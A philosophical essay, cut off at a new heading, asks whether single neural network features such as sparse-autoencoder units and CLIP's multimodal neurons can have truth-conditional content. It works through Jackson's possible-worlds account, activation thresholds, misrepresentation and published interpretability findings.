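# Whether individual neural network features can have truth-conditional semantic content

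## What a feature is and what truth conditions are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal parts. Researchers often say that some part of an image classifier represents dogs, or that some part of a language model represents a particular bridge, and they call such parts features. Truth-conditional semantics is an older body of theory, from philosophy and linguistics, about what it is for a sentence to have a meaning. On that theory, someone who knows what a sentence means knows how things would have to be for it to be true. The question is whether a single feature ever has the kind of content that semantics assigns to sentences, which is true in some circumstances and false in others.

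*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The feature is strongly active on text about trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, and the researchers labelled it "transit infrastructure". One passage that activates it is about the underwater rail tunnel between Oakland and San Francisco.

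Suppose a novelist describes a tunnel under a sea that has no tunnel, and the feature is active again. The activity is false if its content is that such a tunnel exists, but true if its content is only that the passage mentions transit infrastructure. Perhaps the content is just the concept *transit infrastructure*, which is neither true nor false on its own. Or the activity might be a mere effect of certain words and have no content. The description so far is compatible with all four possibilities.

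### Activations, directions and the methods that find them

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives from the previous layer by weights set during training, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total. A layer's activation on a given input is the list of its neurons' outputs. If the layer has *d* neurons, its activation is a list of *d* numbers, or a point in *d*-dimensional space. Language models take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an activation for each token in every layer.

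Early researchers studied neurons one at a time and found some that responded to one recognisable thing. Many others were polysemantic, meaning strongly active on several things with nothing obvious in common. Researchers therefore turned to directions in activation space. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across neurons (neuron 3 up, neuron 17 down by twice as much), and an activation can lie more or less far along it. A single neuron is the special case in which only one neuron's value changes.

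According to the linear representation hypothesis, a layer's activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, use a formula that amounts to this:

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Here h(x) is the activation on input x. Each dᵢ is a direction that stays the same for every input, and each fᵢ(x) is a number that measures how strongly that direction is present on input x. The sum is linear, but the numbers fᵢ(x) can depend on the input in as complicated a way as the network allows.

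The formula allows *n*, the number of directions, to exceed *d*, the number of neurons. Researchers call this superposition. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *d*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in small networks that had to represent five input quantities in two dimensions. When the quantities were usually all present, a network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

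The directions in the pentagon interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an activation one unit along one direction also lies about 0.31 units (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour and about −0.81 units along each of the other two. A later step can remove this interference by discarding negative and small values, provided that few quantities are present at once.

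Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because each neuron would take part in many directions, but it remains a hypothesis about large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with more neurons than they need. It describes the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

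Researchers can look for these directions, if they exist, by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. Its encoder computes a value for each of its units, fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ), where the weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ are learned in training. Its decoder approximates h as a sum of directions, one per unit and each scaled by fᵢ, plus a constant. Training penalises both the error in this approximation and the total activity of the units. The second penalty pushes most units to zero on any given input.

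Templeton and colleagues trained three of these autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The transit infrastructure feature is a unit of the smallest autoencoder. The autoencoder learned it without any instruction to look for transit, and people labeled it afterwards by reading the passages on which it was active. An autoencoder of a different size may divide the same activations differently.

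With a probe, the researcher picks the property first. She might take sentences labeled as having singular or plural subjects, record a layer's activations, and train a simple classifier to tell singular from plural using only those activations. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about number, but she has to intervene on them to show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite experiments in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations and made the model worse at subject-verb agreement.

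Steering is another intervention. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs, so that h becomes h + c·dᵢ, and observes the effect on the output.

### Two uses of the word "feature"

So far "feature" has meant something inside a network. Much of the literature also uses the word for the property of the input that the internal item detects, and authors switch between the two uses. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post by a philosopher on the forum LessWrong, collects examples. In a 2020 paper on circuits, Chris Olah and colleagues describe features as "connected by weights", which only internal items can be. They also describe neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", where the features are properties of dogs. Elhage and colleagues mostly mean the property, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve, but they also count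 curve detectors as a feature.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also shifts between two meanings of "feature". It first uses the word for the "meaningful concepts" that networks represent, and a few paragraphs later for the units of the autoencoder. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* is more consistent. It calls a pattern in the data a "feature" and the internal direction a "feature vector".

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend distinguishing the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*, as philosophers of mind have long done. The vehicle is whatever does the representing, such as the lines on a map, and the content is what it represents, such as the territory. The two have different properties, so a crease in the map is not a crease in the landscape. The distinction also separates two lines of research. Researchers studying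 content ask, for example, whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy things, while those studying vehicles ask whether it does so with single neurons or with directions spread over many.

The internal use of "feature" is the relevant one for the question of truth conditions. On this use, a feature is a neuron, a direction or an autoencoder unit that takes a value on each input, and its content is what it represents, if it represents anything. The question would hardly make sense on the other use, because a feature such as redness isn't about anything and so has no truth conditions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) identifies roughly the same idea in the field's competing definitions, which all refer to internal units that researchers can intervene on, whether neurons, directions or components of a circuit.

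Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, counting an internal structure as a feature only if its activation predicts the presence or expression of some concept and is causally relevant to it. That standard may be sensible for laboratory work, but it settles by definition much of the question of whether features have content. The looser usage leaves open the possibility that a feature, even one with a neat label, has no content at all.

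### Truth conditions and possibilities

Carston's *Truth-conditional semantics* describes the theory as centred on the relation between language and the world. On this theory, speakers understand their language because they know, for any sentence, how the world would have to be for it to be true. Possible-worlds semantics makes this precise by defining the content of a sentence, which philosophers call a proposition, as the set of possibilities in which the sentence is true. A possibility, or possible world, is a complete way things might be. Equivalently, a proposition is a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each possibility.

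Truth conditions cover possibilities that are not actual because sentences with the same truth-value can differ in content. "Barack Obama was the president of the United States" and "John Key was the prime minister of New Zealand" are both true, but a person can easily believe one without believing the other. The two sentences differ in content because things could have gone in ways that would make only one of them true.

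Parts of sentences need contents too. Suppose a town has one bridge and one tunnel, each either open or closed. If we ignore everything else about the town, there are four possibilities.

| Possibility | Things that are open | "The bridge is open" | "The tunnel is open" | "Something is open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | bridge, tunnel | true | true | true |
| w₂ | bridge | true | false | true |
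| w₃ | tunnel | false | true | true |
| w₄ | nothing | false | false | false |

The content of "the bridge is open" is the set {w₁, w₂}. The content of the predicate "is open" is the function given by the first two columns, which takes each possibility to the set of things that are open in it. This function is not true or false, but applying it to a thing yields something that is. For the bridge, we collect the possibilities whose set includes it, which gives {w₁, w₂} again. Esipova, Theiler and Champollion (2020), in *Introduction to Semantics*, describe the content of an intransitive verb as an "unsaturated proposition", a function that takes an individual and returns a set of worlds. Predicates and names have what philosophers call sub-propositional content, which means that they contribute to truth conditions without having any of their own.

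The table also shows how a survey of the actual facts can mislead. Suppose w₂ is the actual world. Then "is open" and "is a bridge" apply to exactly the same things, so someone who inspected only the actual town could not tell which of the two a stranger's word meant. The two predicates apply to different things in w₁, where the tunnel is open as well. Anyone who infers a feature's content from a finite set of inputs runs the same risk.

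The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) treats a well-known objection as the central problem for possible-worlds semantics. "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" are both true in every possibility, so the theory gives them the same content, although a child may believe the first and have no view about the second. Some philosophers reply from within the framework. Others add impossible worlds, or replace sets of worlds with propositions that have objects and properties as constituents. The objection is a limited but real problem for features. If one feature were for three-sided polygons and another for three-angled ones, possible-worlds semantics would have to give them the same content, since any possible polygon with three sides also has three angles, and vice versa.

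Things other than sentences may also have truth conditions. On the philosopher Frank Jackson's criterion, to represent how things are, in any medium, is to divide the possibilities into those that accord with the representation and those that don't. A feature divides inputs into those on which its value exceeds some threshold, called its activation set, and the rest. This does not yet divide the possibilities, because the inputs are texts or images, and a text is not a complete way things might be. The same sentence about a tunnel can appear in a world with the tunnel and in a world without it.

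### Three questions about one feature

To show that a feature represents a concept, Templeton and colleagues set out to establish both specificity and influence. Specificity means that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active. Influence means that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour to match. To measure specificity for a transit infrastructure feature and three others, they had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, score about a thousand activations of each on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The inputs with strong activations all scored as highly consistent with the label. Inputs with weaker activations included related material.

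That is decent evidence that the feature carries information, and interventions can add evidence that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner argue that even both together don't establish representation, because a representation must be capable of being wrong and a mere link in a causal chain is not. They describe a further test. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. A researcher can check whether the probe decodes "plural" from the activation, and whether pushing the activation towards "singular" corrects the verb. If both happen, she has some evidence that the model misrepresented the subject. But she can call the activation's value an error only if she already has a theory of what the activation is supposed to track.

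*Can what a feature represents be true or false?* A feature could pass every test of representation and still have only the content of a predicate. Williams and colleagues, following the philosopher David Chalmers, complain that generic talk of features hides this, since an internal item might represent an object, a property, a relation or an entire fact. The label "transit infrastructure" is a noun phrase, which suggests a predicate, but people chose the label, and the content need not share its grammar. A predicate gets truth conditions when something supplies a subject for it. In a language model, the place in the text where the feature is active might supply one, so that its activity would mean "*this* passage concerns transit infrastructure". Whether the place does supply a subject is a substantive question. Even when a state has a proposition as its content, whether the state can be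 false depends on the attitude involved. Believing that the house is on fire and intending that it be on fire are different attitudes to the same proposition, and only the belief is false if there is no fire.

Philosophers of language separate semantic theories, which assign contents to expressions, from metasemantic theories, which identify the facts that give expressions those contents. David Lewis drew this distinction in 1970 and warned that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the two kinds of theory to the work of two anthropologists, one who records a community's table manners and one who asks how a set of manners comes to govern a community. A metasemantic theory of features would explain why a feature has one content and not another. The explanation might be what causes the feature to be active, what the rest of the network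 does with it, or what training selected it for.

The wormholes show why the last question matters for the other two. Suppose two researchers both see that the feature is active on trains, tunnels and occasionally a wormhole. One thinks its content is transit infrastructure and counts the wormhole as a mistake, while the other thinks it is broader, such as ways of getting from one place to another, and sees no mistake. The researchers can't settle this with more examples of the feature's activity unless they first agree on what would make one of them right.

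## A single unit with a threshold, and Jackson's criterion

Jackson's criterion bears on the dispute over the wormhole but can't settle it, because it is an account of what a content is and leaves open why a given state has the content it has. Jackson developed it for beliefs, sentences and perceptual experiences. Nobody seems to have published an application of it to neural network features, and Jackson might not accept all of the one below.

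### What the criterion requires

In his 2003 lecture *Narrow Content and Representation*, Jackson holds that a state represents by dividing the possibilities into those that accord with it and those that don't, and he calls the ones that accord with it its content. For example, the discovery that DNA is a double helix selected one structure from the many the molecule might have had. In *Why We Need A-Intensions* (2004), he connects this with learning, which he describes as narrowing the possibilities. Someone who circles part of a map to show where the treasure is narrows its location from anywhere on the map to anywhere in the circle. The circle leaves the treasure's temperature open, so the possibilities that accord with it include some in which the treasure is warm and some in which it is cold. Jackson doesn't claim that this is the only useful notion of content, and he allows that two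 sentences can differ in meaning while dividing the possibilities in the same way.

Plain possible worlds can't capture every content. Suppose Jackson believes that there is an apple above his head, and an exact duplicate of him elsewhere believes that there is an apple above *his* head. An apple above Jackson makes Jackson's belief true but not the duplicate's. Jackson argues that the two men still believe alike, because each takes the region above himself to contain an apple. He therefore treats the content as a set of centred possibilities, which are possible worlds with a marked position. The content of both beliefs is the set of centred possibilities with an apple above the marked position. One belief can be true and the other false because the two men occupy different positions.

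Jackson (2012), in *Perception, Representation, Language*, argues that perceptual experience always needs this treatment. He imagines seeing a cat in front of him and tries to capture the content of the experience without centres. It can't be the set of worlds with a cat in front of one particular point, because the experience doesn't identify the point. It can't be the set of worlds in which exactly one point has a cat in front of it, because the experience is compatible with other cats elsewhere. The set of all worlds with a cat in front of some point or other loses the information that the cat is *here*. With centres, we can say that an experience is accurate if there is a cat in front of the place where someone has it, at the time she has it. Jackson compares this to checking a photograph, for which we need to know where the camera was and when it took the picture.

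Centred possibilities also make predicates and claims more alike. A set of centred possibilities picks out certain positions in each world, much as the predicate "is open" picks out certain things. (Jackson mentions that David Lewis treated beliefs about oneself as ascribing a property to oneself.) So the same set could serve as the predicate *is a passage about transit* or, once something fixes the position, as the claim that *this* passage is about transit.

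Correctness brings in a further complication. Jackson (2005), in *Representation, Truth, Realism*, asks what a barometer reading represents, and replies that there are many right answers, among them the air pressure, the coming weather and the internal state that more immediately produces the reading. Each answer goes with a different mapping from readings to ways things might be. Correctness is therefore relative to a mapping. In slightly simplified form, his definition is:

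> A state S represents correctly relative to a mapping M if and only if M takes S to a set of possibilities that contains the actual one.

For centred contents, the set has to contain the actual world paired with the actual position. People who use a map of the London Underground all have the same mapping in mind, even though they needn't mention it. Jackson concludes that "representation is cheap".

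Jackson illustrates this with beliefs. If materialism is true, the belief that snow is white is a state of the brain, and brain states vary with the temperature around them. So the belief represents the temperature relative to one good mapping. But the belief isn't *about* the temperature, and a cold day doesn't make it false. We need one particular mapping to evaluate it as a belief, which he calls the belief-mapping.

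Jackson treats the question of why that mapping is the right one for beliefs as a separate one, much as Lewis separated semantics from metasemantics. He sketches a functionalist answer. A state N has the content S, as a belief, if N is "a state designed to fit the facts" and N moves its host in ways that tend to satisfy the host's desires if S obtains. He presents this as a theory of what determines content, which is compatible with the content itself being a set of possibilities.

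In a footnote to the 2003 lecture, Jackson declines to use "representational content" for whatever a state co-varies with, as some writers do. He thinks causal relations between a subject and its surroundings help determine content. But contact with a thing is not enough to give anyone beliefs about it, since people saw lightning for centuries without believing that there were electrons. Jackson therefore doesn't support the claim that a feature's content is the set of inputs on which it is active. That set yields one mapping, but his criterion doesn't determine whether it is the mapping that matters.

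One piece of his advice is hard to follow with features. He recommends starting from what our words and beliefs are about, because we are surer of that than of any theory of how they came to be about it. English speakers know which property "square" stands for, but nobody is similarly sure what the transit infrastructure feature stands for, because its content is what is in dispute.

### A unit with three inputs

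Consider a unit in an image classifier that receives three numbers from earlier layers, each of them 0 or 1. D is 1 when those layers register a dog, F is 1 when they register some other furry animal, and B is 1 when they register blur. The unit computes

f = 2D + 1.2F − 0.5B

and counts as active when f is above a threshold. There are eight combinations of inputs.

| Input | f | Active at 0 | Active at 1 | Active at 1.3 | Active at 1.6 |
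|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog and other animal, sharp | 3.2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| dog and other animal, blurred | 2.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| dog alone, sharp | 2.0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| dog alone, blurred | 1.5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| other animal alone, sharp | 1.2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| other animal alone, blurred | 0.7 | yes | no | no | no |
| no animal, sharp | 0.0 | no | no | no | no |
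| no animal, blurred | −0.5 | no | no | no | no |

Suppose these eight rows are all the possibilities. With a threshold of 1.3, the unit is active in exactly the four that contain a dog. Because it divides the possibilities this way, its activity might seem to represent that there is a dog.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, adopt something close to this as a definition. They define a concept as a set of data points, so the set of inputs that activate a unit is a concept whether or not people have a word for it. This definition is useful for measuring how well a unit's set overlaps with a set that people have labelled. They don't offer it as a theory of truth conditions, and it would be a poor one.

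Each row of the table is an input, and an input can occur in very different possibilities, as the sentence about the tunnel can. A photograph of a stuffed toy could make D equal to 1, so the row for "dog alone, sharp" covers some possibilities with a dog in front of the camera and some with only a toy.

The division of inputs does give us one division of possibilities, with every centred possibility in which this unit is now receiving an input with D = 1 on one side. But then the unit's activity would be about its own input, much as a barometer reading can represent the state of the barometer's mechanism. For the activity to have content about dogs, we need a mapping that continues from the input to the scene. Under that mapping, the unit's activity on the stuffed toy is a mistake, though it is correct under the mapping that stops at the input.

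Jackson's remarks about photographs suggest that, on the longer mapping, the content would be the set of centred possibilities with a dog in front of the marked position. The marked position would be the camera's position when it took the picture. It couldn't be the position of the computer running the classifier, which may be in another country and may process the picture years later. The formula for f doesn't refer to a camera, so this part of the content has to come from facts about how the classifier gets its images.

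The interpretation of the unit as representing dogs also has to come from outside the formula. Suppose D recorded whether a loan applicant owned a house, F whether she had a job, and B whether she had missed a payment. The weights and the values of f would be the same as before, but nobody would say that the unit represented dogs. Similarly, when Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss how a variable in the middle of a computation gets its content in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, they explicitly assume that the inputs and outputs already have theirs.

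Perhaps a richer network would need less outside information to determine what its representations mean. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, defines the ambiguity of a representation as the conditional entropy H(I|R), the uncertainty that remains about its interpretation I once we know the representation R. He trained networks to classify handwritten digits and found that the pattern of connections could determine the content of a representation unambiguously. He could also decode each input neuron's location in the image from the connections, with an R² of up to 0.844 (a perfect score is 1). This is evidence that relations among many neurons can greatly narrow the possible interpretations, but a single unit with three weights has so little structure that the loan interpretation fits it as well as the dog interpretation does.

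### Thresholds, degrees and probabilities

Let's grant that D, F and B have their intended meanings, and go back to treating the eight rows as the possibilities. The unit still doesn't divide the rows in just one way. Its eight values are all different, so a threshold can fall in any of the seven gaps between them, and each gap gives a different activation set. At a threshold of 0, the set contains every row with any furry animal. At 1, it contains every row with a dog, plus the sharp images of other animals. At 1.6, it contains every row with a dog except the one that shows a blurred dog alone. At 2.5, it contains only the rows that show a dog with another animal.

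The formula gives no reason to choose the dog division over the other six. Thresholds from 1.2 up to 1.5 produce it, a gap of 0.3, which is the narrowest of the seven. Choosing the widest gap, as one might when sorting measurements into natural groups, would give a tie between "some furry animal" and "a dog with another animal", each with a gap of 0.7.

In many networks a unit passes nothing on unless its value is positive, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues use zero as the threshold. But which inputs exceed zero depends on the unit's offset. For the toy unit, a threshold of zero gives "some furry animal", whereas after subtracting 1.3 from f it gives exactly the dogs. So zero is significant only if the offset is, for instance because training adjusted it. Small adjustments can change which inputs activate a unit. In one step of a proof in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning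 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), shrinking a unit's weights and slightly raising its threshold removes one sub-concept from the activation set and leaves the others in place.

A Top-K autoencoder has no fixed threshold. It keeps only the *k* largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero. Suppose *k* is 1 and the toy unit has a single competitor, whose value is 2.5F. On images of other animals alone, the competitor's value is 2.5, which is larger than the toy unit's 1.2 or 0.7. On images with a dog, the toy unit's value is always larger. The toy unit is then active on exactly the dog images, with its original weights and a threshold of zero. If the competitor's value were 3F, the toy unit would be set to zero on blurred images of a dog with another animal. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of competition can help in practice. They tested autoencoders on ten kinds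 of object in images and five levels of star rating in reviews, and for 12 of the 15 the best match to the human labels was a single Top-K unit. But a Top-K unit's activation set depends on the values of other units, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to read a unit's content off its own formula.

Researchers have often avoided choosing a threshold by looking only at the inputs with the strongest activations. For the toy unit, this would suggest the label "a dog with another furry animal". La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that labels based on a neuron's highest activations leave out most of its behaviour. They divide a neuron's activations into several ranges and describe each one separately. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) applies the same method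 and finds that the quality of the descriptions gives no reason to ignore the lower ranges. But in the lowest range, most neurons get much the same label, often a generic one such as "sky or blue". It seems unlikely that all of those neurons represent the sky whenever they are barely active.

A threshold that the rest of the network applies would be better motivated. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* raises the possibility that a network uses only a neuron's highest activations to process specific concepts. If the next layer of our classifier contained a unit that computed max(0, f − 1.3), that unit would output 0 for every value of f up to 1.3, which would give us a reason to set the threshold there. But a second unit in the same layer might compute max(0, f), and the network would then apply two thresholds, 0 and 1.3. One can reply that f represents a dog in relation to the first unit and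 a furry animal in relation to the second.

Hacohen and Vishne (2024) make a similar point about neuroscience. They report that neuroscientists routinely treat a single neural state as representing several distinct contents, and they conclude that neural representations depend partly on the explanatory interests of the people who study them. Jackson would probably agree that interests affect which mapping we mention, but he would add that the mappings and the patterns they pick out in the world exist regardless of anyone's interests.

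Letting content come in degrees would not remove the need for a threshold. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack describes a common working assumption that a neuron fires more strongly the closer a stimulus is to the neuron's ideal stimulus. The toy unit's ideal is a sharp image of a dog with another animal. Adding a cat to a picture of a dog raises f by 1.2, but it doesn't make the picture any more a picture of a dog. A blurred dog alone, at 1.5, is also closer in value to a sharp cat than to a sharp dog. So if the degrees measure anything, they measure resemblance to this rather odd ideal. They rank the possibilities, but we still need a cut-off to call anything true or false.

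We could also avoid thresholds by treating f like the barometer, with each value having its own content. A value of 1.5 would then pick out just one row, a blurred dog alone. This gives a unique answer, but the content is far more specific than *dog*, and it depends on what the weights happen to be. If the weight on F were 1.5 instead of 1.2, a sharp cat would also have the value 1.5, and the two rows would share a reading.

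A third repair treats the value of f as a probability. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should look for a system's attitudes to propositions, including its credences, or degrees of belief. A credence of 0.25 that it will rain is an attitude to the proposition that it will rain. Perhaps higher values of f are higher credences that there is a dog. This fits the toy case badly, because anyone who knows the exact value of f can be certain whether there is a dog. The probability of a dog is 0 when f is 1.2 or below and 1 when f is 1.5 or above, yet f keeps rising to 3.2.

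Noise would make the proposal more realistic. Suppose that random disturbances move f by up to 0.2 in either direction. Then a value of 1.35 could come from a sharp image of a cat or a blurred image of a dog. If the two are equally common, and all disturbances equally likely, the probability of a dog is one half. If the cat images are three times as common, it is one quarter. So the right probability depends on how often different images turn up, which the formula for f doesn't specify. The proposal also assumes what we were trying to find, because a credence must be in something, and if we say that f is a credence that there is a dog, we have already chosen the dog division.

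### Error

Suppose someone picks a threshold and identifies the unit's content with its activation set, the inputs on which the unit is active. The content is then true of an input exactly when the unit is active on it, so the unit is never active when its content is false.

If a fault changed the weight on F from 1.2 to 1.6, the unit, with its threshold of 1.3, would become active on sharp images of cats. On the present view, it would then have a new content, about which it could not be mistaken, although we would like to say that it had started to make mistakes. By contrast, a printing error can make Jackson's map of the Underground show the wrong number of stations.

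Something similar happens with real autoencoder units. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. For each letter of the alphabet, they took the most selective unit that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. The unit's activation set closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The unit for *b*, for instance, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder has learned a nearby concept, roughly that of the letter occurring near the start. That may be right, but if activation sets are concepts by definition, a unit can't have the concept of an initial *b* and misapply it to "getBean". Any mismatch is between the unit and the human label.

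The activation-set view rules out error only when nobody intervenes on the network. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that compares two pairs of objects, in which one variable records whether the two faces in the second pair have the same expression. If a researcher forces this variable to 0 while both faces are smiling, it misrepresents them. She could likewise force f to 2 on an image with no animal in it, and the unit would be active outside A. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes the requirement that a representation can be wrong to mean that researchers can intervene on it. But this does little to help the activation-set view, because a researcher can force any variable to a value it wouldn't otherwise have, including the brightness of a single pixel. It also leaves out ordinary errors, such as when a classifier calls a cat a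 dog without any intervention.

Geiger and colleagues discuss ordinary errors and acknowledge the difficulty they raise. A network might match their circuit except on one pair of different objects, for which it goes into the state it normally has for matching objects and gives the wrong answer. To call this misrepresentation, as seems natural, we have to prefer the original circuit even though it describes the network less accurately than a circuit amended to include the odd case, which the network would match perfectly. As possible reasons for this preference, they suggest that the simpler circuit might predict more in general, or that a larger system might treat the odd response as something to correct.

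The toy unit presents the same choice at a threshold of 1. "A dog" describes its activation set with one exception, the sharp image of another animal, and adding "or another animal in a sharp image" removes that exception. The unit makes a mistake only if its content is "a dog", the less accurate description. A theory that allows error therefore needs a reason to prefer that description, perhaps based on what training rewarded.

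### Does everything that varies represent something?

If a function takes at least two values, we can put a threshold between them and divide its inputs into two nonempty groups. The brightness of the top left pixel divides inputs this way, and so does a unit with random weights. There are 254 ways to divide the toy unit's eight rows into nonempty active and inactive groups, and units that apply a threshold to a weighted sum can produce 102 of them. If dividing inputs were enough for representing something, it would be no achievement to discover that a feature represents something.

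One response is to accept this. Jackson already counts the rings of a tree as representing its age, relative to a mapping. Chalmers thinks it plausible that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees, although it doesn't have beliefs in the ordinary sense. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, use a stricter notion. They point out that smoke indicates fire but doesn't represent it in any meaningful way, and they require that a representation be able to occur when what it represents is absent. The disagreement is partly about how to use a word. Even if we side with Jackson and call all of these representations, we still have to show that the mapping to dogs matters more than the mapping to furry animals or to blur.

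Another response, which is correct, is that the objection confuses inputs with possibilities. Dividing *inputs* is therefore not sufficient for truth-conditional content. It isn't necessary either, because a sign that reads "Bridge closed" has truth conditions even though it doesn't vary with anything. Dividing *possibilities* may well be necessary, and must be if Jackson is right.

But divisions of possibilities are also easy to find if we allow any mapping. We could map the toy unit's activity to the set of worlds in which Mount Everest is less than 9,000 metres high, and the unit would then represent something true about Everest relative to that mapping. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this difficulty for theories of computation, arguing that if almost any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, claims about what a system computes become trivial. More recently,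 *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if there are no limits on the mapping. In practice, most researchers allow only linear mappings. A similar rule would exclude some far-fetched interpretations of a feature, but the toy unit is already linear and still permits many divisions.

Jackson's own restriction is that a representation must mark out a region of similar possibilities. He says that the set of worlds where there are bears is "not any old set", because its members have something in common. This restriction would rule out many arbitrary sets, and it counts against the division at a threshold of 1, which groups all dogs with sharp images of other animals. But *furry animal* and *bright at the top left* mark out such regions at least as well as *dog* does, so the restriction doesn't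 settle which of the reasonable contents a unit has, or whether it has any.

A theory of what determines a state's content is still missing. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, say that a good one for neural networks should distinguish genuine content from mere correlation and explain how error is possible. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites Jerry Fodor's argument that the causes of a state aren't enough to fix its content, and adds that we have to consider what the larger system is set up to do with the state. Jackson's functionalist sketch can accommodate both suggestions, since it appeals to what a state is designed for and to how it moves its host. Neither part of the sketch applies to the toy unit, because the unit has no training history, nothing reads its output, and it doesn't belong to a system with anything like desires.

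## A dog detector in an image classifier

Units in image classifiers have a training history, later layers that use their output, and human users. Philosophers have built theories of content on each of these. Most researchers would call a unit a dog detector if it is active on dogs and sometimes also on foxes, dog-like textures or the written word "dog". It isn't obvious why they should, since "dog or fox" fits the unit's behaviour better than "dog" does, and a list of the pixel patterns that activate it would fit perfectly.

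### Neurons that respond to pictures and to words

The best-known units of this kind are in CLIP, a vision system that OpenAI announced in early 2021. OpenAI trained CLIP's two networks, one for images and one for text, together on pictures and captions from the internet, so that a picture and its own caption would produce similar lists of numbers and mismatched pairs would not. To classify a picture, a user types in some labels, and CLIP picks the label whose list is most similar to the picture's.

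In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied neurons near the end of the image network. For each neuron, they looked at the dataset pictures that activated it most, artificial images optimised to activate it, and the English words that activated it most when printed as images. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable and another 18% polysemantic. Many neurons responded to one subject in very different forms. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, and images of the written word "spider".

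One of CLIP's neurons was active on dogs. Researchers built a sparse classifier on top of CLIP's neurons, using an average of three for each category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In this classifier, the dog neuron counted as evidence for Siberian huskies, papillons, border collies and other breeds, although CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet.

Because the neurons respond to writing, handwritten words can change how CLIP classifies an image. When Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a neuron that is active on piggy banks and on the string "$$$". The researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this neuron.

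Models newer than the 2021 one still have this weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading words lowered accuracy by an average of 26%. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes how to find and suppress the components of CLIP that make it sensitive to writing. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied versions of CLIP that use attention heads, components that gather information from different patches of an image. They found that some heads respond mostly to the shapes of objects and others mostly to printed words. When they turned the word heads' attention away from the image patches, accuracy improved by up to 46.9% on pictures with misleading words and fell by at most 1% on ordinary pictures.

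To compare theories, suppose an image classifier has a *dog unit* that resembles CLIP's dog neuron. It is active on dogs, foxes, a rug with dog-like fur, and a card with "dog" written on it. Let P be the property of being a pixel pattern that activates the unit. The table gives five candidates for the unit's content and shows whether each would be true of what is in front of the camera.

| In front of the camera | *dog* | *dog or fox* | *dog-like texture* | *dog, or the word "dog"* | *pixel pattern of type P* |
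|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | true | true | true | true | true |
| a fox | false | true | true | false | true |
| a furry rug | false | false | true | false | true |
| a card reading "dog" | false | false | false | true | true |

Each column divides the possibilities differently. The unit makes three mistakes in the table if its content is *dog* and none if its content is *pixel pattern of type P*.

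### Causes and the disjunction problem

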